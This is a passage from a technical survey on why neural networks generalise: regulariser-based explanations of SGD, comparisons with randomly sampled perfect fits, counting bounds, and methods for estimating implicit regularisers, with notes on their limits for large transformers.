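Training can generalise for reasons other than its favoured cost. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) studies stochastic convex optimisation, where each example defines a convex loss on the weights and the aim is a low average loss over the distribution that the examples come from. After one pass of SGD through $T$ examples, the average of the iterates provably has an expected loss within $B\rho/\sqrt T$ of the best, where $B$ is the radius of the allowed region and $\rho$ bounds the gradients. With $B=\rho=1$ and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.01.

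They then looked for a regulariser $r$ that could account for this success. They count $r$ as failing if some other point has no more training loss than SGD's solution and a clearly smaller $r$. Their basic example is the loss

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\min_{a\ge0}\,(w-v_a)^\top\Sigma\,(w-v_a),\qquad v_a=(a,1),\quad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every point $(a,1)$ with $a\ge0$ is a minimum, and the one closest to the origin is $(0,1)$. But the direction of steepest descent at the origin is $(\tfrac12,1)$, so gradient flow moves to the right as it rises. It later moves straight up and ends at about $(0.192,1)$. On the simpler loss $\frac12(w_2-1)^2$, gradient flow from the origin ends at $(0,1)$.

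Both end points minimise both losses, so a function $r$ that training always minimises must have the same value at each. A strongly convex $r$, such as a squared norm, is lower at the points between them, which also minimise both losses, so no strongly convex $r$ can describe both runs. Dauber and colleagues changed the shape of the set of minima to extend the argument to every regulariser that varies away from the origin and satisfies a mild continuity condition. Vardi and Shamir used similar reasoning for a single ReLU neuron.

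A regulariser $r$ could still depend on the distribution of the data, as long as it did not depend on the particular sample. Dauber and colleagues tested this possibility with a problem in which most examples have their own pair of weights. A coin flip decides which of two directions the example pushes its pair in, and the loss is flat once the pair has moved. SGD's solution therefore depends on the coin flips, and all the solutions it could have reached have the same training loss. With a step size of about $1/\sqrt T$, two typical solutions are a fixed distance apart, because their squared distance is a sum of about $T$ terms of order $1/T$. A strongly convex $r$ has only one minimum in the region between them, so SGD usually does not reach it.

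For an arbitrary regulariser $r$, they considered all the points whose training loss and $r$ are no larger than those of SGD's solution. In their construction, this set is so rich that, for some other convex learning problem, it contains a point with zero training loss but positive expected loss. A small $r$ would therefore not guarantee that SGD's solution predicts well without further facts about the problem.

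This is a demanding test, because $r$ has to guarantee good predictions on every convex problem. For linear prediction, a bound on the norm guarantees good predictions in any number of dimensions, as the $2BR/\sqrt n$ result shows. The construction also needs as many dimensions as examples, up to a constant factor. With far more examples than dimensions, any method whose solutions stay within a ball generalises. Dauber and colleagues point out that SGD is stable in their examples, so an algorithm can be stable even where they find no adequate regulariser.

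### Perfect fits drawn at random

If gradient descent's preference is why networks predict well, perfect fits found in other ways should predict worse. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this by repeatedly drawing all the weights at random until the network classified every training example correctly, a method called guess and check. They also tried a search method that uses no gradients. With very few training examples, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

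According to slides for a talk on the paper, the network was a LeNet, a small convolutional network, with over 10,000 parameters. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes. Larger sets are impractical because a random classifier fits $n$ binary labels with probability $2^{-n}$, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 images and 1 in 4.3 billion for 32.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and found that the choice of initial weights had worsened SGD's results. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, and SGD practically stops. This does not affect random sampling, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its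 classifications.

Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Initial weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | standard (Kaiming) scale | 96.3% |

The architecture and the 16 images alone account for 32.8 of the 46.3 percentage points by which SGD beats chance. But SGD also reduces the error to 3.7%, compared with 17.2% for random sampling. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from randomly drawn perfect fits, test accuracy improved in almost every case.

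They then varied the size of the network, using LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The smallest LeNet had one filter in its first layer instead of the original six. For each training set size, they collected 100 networks per method that fit the training data perfectly, and repeated this with four different sets of images.

| Change | Randomly sampled fits | SGD |
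|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | Test accuracy about the same, and a perfect fit no rarer | Test accuracy rises and the margin grows |
| More layers | Test accuracy falls, and a perfect fit becomes rarer | Test accuracy falls or stays the same |

The benefit of width therefore comes from SGD, while the harm from depth comes from the architecture. Peleg and Hein limit the conclusion about depth to small training sets, since deeper networks often do better with more data. They also found that the narrowest network predicted well after training on 400 images, so good weights existed, but SGD had not found them with fewer images.

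Chiang and colleagues concluded that width also helps random sampling from comparing networks with similar normalised losses. They normalised each output by the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, which Peleg and Hein argue is not comparable between networks of different widths. When Peleg and Hein instead normalised by how sharply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. They base their own conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

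### Why random fits can predict well

A counting argument explains how random sampling can succeed. Suppose a share $p$ of all weight settings predicts correctly everywhere, and call a setting bad if it is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. A bad setting fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Once $n$ is well above $\ln(1/p)/\varepsilon$, very few of the settings that fit are bad. For $p=2^{-1000}$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this threshold is about 7,000 examples, however many weights the network has.

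The share $p$ can be larger than one might expect, because a large network can contain a small one in many ways. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, estimated this share for ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ with continuous weights in a bounded range. They assume that a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ reproduces the target to within a small tolerance. A random perfect fit then errs by more than the tolerance on a share of new inputs of order

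$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

up to logarithms and factors for the input and output dimensions. The product $wWD$ is roughly the number of connections into the small network's neurons that have to take particular values. The remaining weights are free.

For $w=10$, $d=3$, $W=1000$ and $D=10$, the product $wdWD$ is 300,000, while the network has about 10 million weights. The logarithms remove most of this advantage. With 784 inputs, weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the full formula gives about 9 million divided by $n$, even with its leading constant set to 1. That constant also grows with the number of inputs. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales but does not predict its size for a realistic network.

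Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt a share $\epsilon$ of the labels. With enough data and a suitably deep network, their bound on the error is then of order $W\epsilon$. At width 1,000, this bound is useless if one label in a thousand is wrong. Both bounds get worse with width, whereas in Peleg and Hein's experiments SGD improved with width.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that random sampling for matrix factorisation generalises worse as the factors get wider and better as the product gets deeper. The limits of random matrices suggest that width hurts because the product of two very wide random factors is close to a matrix with independent Gaussian entries, so the known entries carry almost no information about the missing ones. Depth probably helps because the largest singular value in a product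 of many random matrices far exceeds the others, which makes the product close to rank 1.

Depth helps in this problem because the true matrix has low rank, but it hurt in the small image tasks. Random sampling is thus biased towards certain solutions. This bias comes from the architecture and may or may not suit the data. It does not depend on kinetic energy or distance from the start, because random sampling involves no training path.

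### Estimating the regulariser from a trained network

Another way to connect theory with real networks is to measure the preference directly. Rudoler and colleagues do this by fitting the coefficients $\Lambda$ of a penalty $R(\theta,\Lambda)$ to the loss gradient left after training. For the penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, least squares gives

$$\hat\lambda=-\frac{\theta\cdot\nabla L}{2\|\theta\|^2}.$$

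Their fit statistic is the share of the squared loss gradient that the penalty explains,

$$R^2_{\text{grad}}=1-\frac{\|\nabla L+\nabla R\|^2}{\|\nabla L\|^2}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the penalty explains nothing.

They first trained ReLU networks with 36 combinations of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties. The method accurately recovered penalties of intermediate strength. Very weak penalties affected the gradient too little to be recovered accurately. Very strong ones pushed the weights so close to zero that the two types of penalty became indistinguishable after the smoothing the method needs.

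For early stopping in a regression with ten weights, Ali and colleagues' exact penalty is a symmetric matrix with 55 free entries, but one trained model gives only ten equations. Rudoler and colleagues recovered the whole matrix by combining at least ten models, each trained for 500 steps on different targets. They also fitted a diagonal penalty to a single model. Retraining with this penalty gave the same weights as early stopping even though it differed from the theoretical matrix, so reproducing the weights is not enough to identify the penalty.

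A high fit statistic is not enough either. For example, suppose two independent weights have losses with curvatures 1 and 0.1, both minimised at 1. Gradient flow from zero, stopped at time 1, gives weights of 0.632 and 0.095. The best single ridge coefficient is $\hat\lambda=0.295$, and it explains 99% of the squared gradient. But retraining with this penalty gives 0.629 and 0.145, so the second weight is about 50% too large. This error barely lowers the statistic because the first weight has a much larger gradient.

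Rudoler and colleagues tested dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, on 480 networks trained on 54,000 MNIST images. The networks had three or five hidden layers and up to 512 neurons per layer. Theory for linear models links dropout to a form of $\ell_2$ penalty, but here ridge, the standard $\ell_2$ penalty, explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. For ten of the networks, they then replaced dropout with the fitted penalty and retrained from the same initial weights.

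| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| With dropout | 98.345% |
| Without dropout | 97.86% |
| Without dropout, with the fitted ridge penalty | 97.85% |

The fitted penalty reproduced none of dropout's benefit. Its strength was only about $10^{-9}$, because the networks fitted every training image and the remaining gradient was tiny.

The method can measure what dropout, early stopping or finite steps add, but it cannot measure the preference that comes from the starting point and the way the weights enter the model, which is what most of the theorems describe. At a perfect fit the loss gradient is zero, so the estimated penalty is zero too. A second version compares the steps along the whole training path with those of a reference method. With gradient flow as the reference, it recovered the penalty $\frac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2$ for finite steps. Measured this way, gradient flow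 itself has no regulariser, although in a linear model it selects the fit nearest its starting point.

There are also statistical limits. The penalty cannot have more coefficients than the network has weights, and penalties with similar gradients are hard to tell apart.

### From the theorems to large transformers

Many of the theorems assume that training ends at a perfect fit or separates the classes. A language model that predicts the next token can do neither, because the same text can continue in different ways, so even the best possible model has a positive loss. There is therefore no nearest perfect fit and no margin over all the examples. If the model sees most of its text only once, the loss on each new batch is already close to a test on unseen text. The main question is then how training reaches a low loss, which a bound on the gap between training and test loss does not answer.

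Most of the results also don't cover the architecture. Acciaio and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer and call deeper ones "a substantial open challenge". The margin theorems require that multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, which skip connections generally prevent.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the cost. On the loss $\frac12\theta^2$ from $\theta=1$, sign descent, which Adam resembles, moves at constant speed 1 and reaches the minimum in time 1. It uses one unit of kinetic energy, but the loss falls by only $\frac12$, so the energy–dissipation identity fails. The slope-weighted length of the path still equals the fall in the loss if we measure distance by the largest change in any weight and slope by the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. That distance depends on the neuron that moves furthest, rather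 than on the mean squared movement, as $W_2$ does. Adam also averages past gradients, so its velocity depends on the history of training as well as on the current weights.

Rudoler and colleagues describe what applying their method to large language models would require. These models go through several stages of training with different data and objectives. To attribute an effect to one component, researchers would have to retrain the model without it, which is expensive. The estimate also needs the training data, the objective and sometimes the state of the optimiser, so published weights are not enough.

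Few experiments have tested the claim in language models. Whittle and colleagues fine-tuned a small one, but tested only a penalty added to training.
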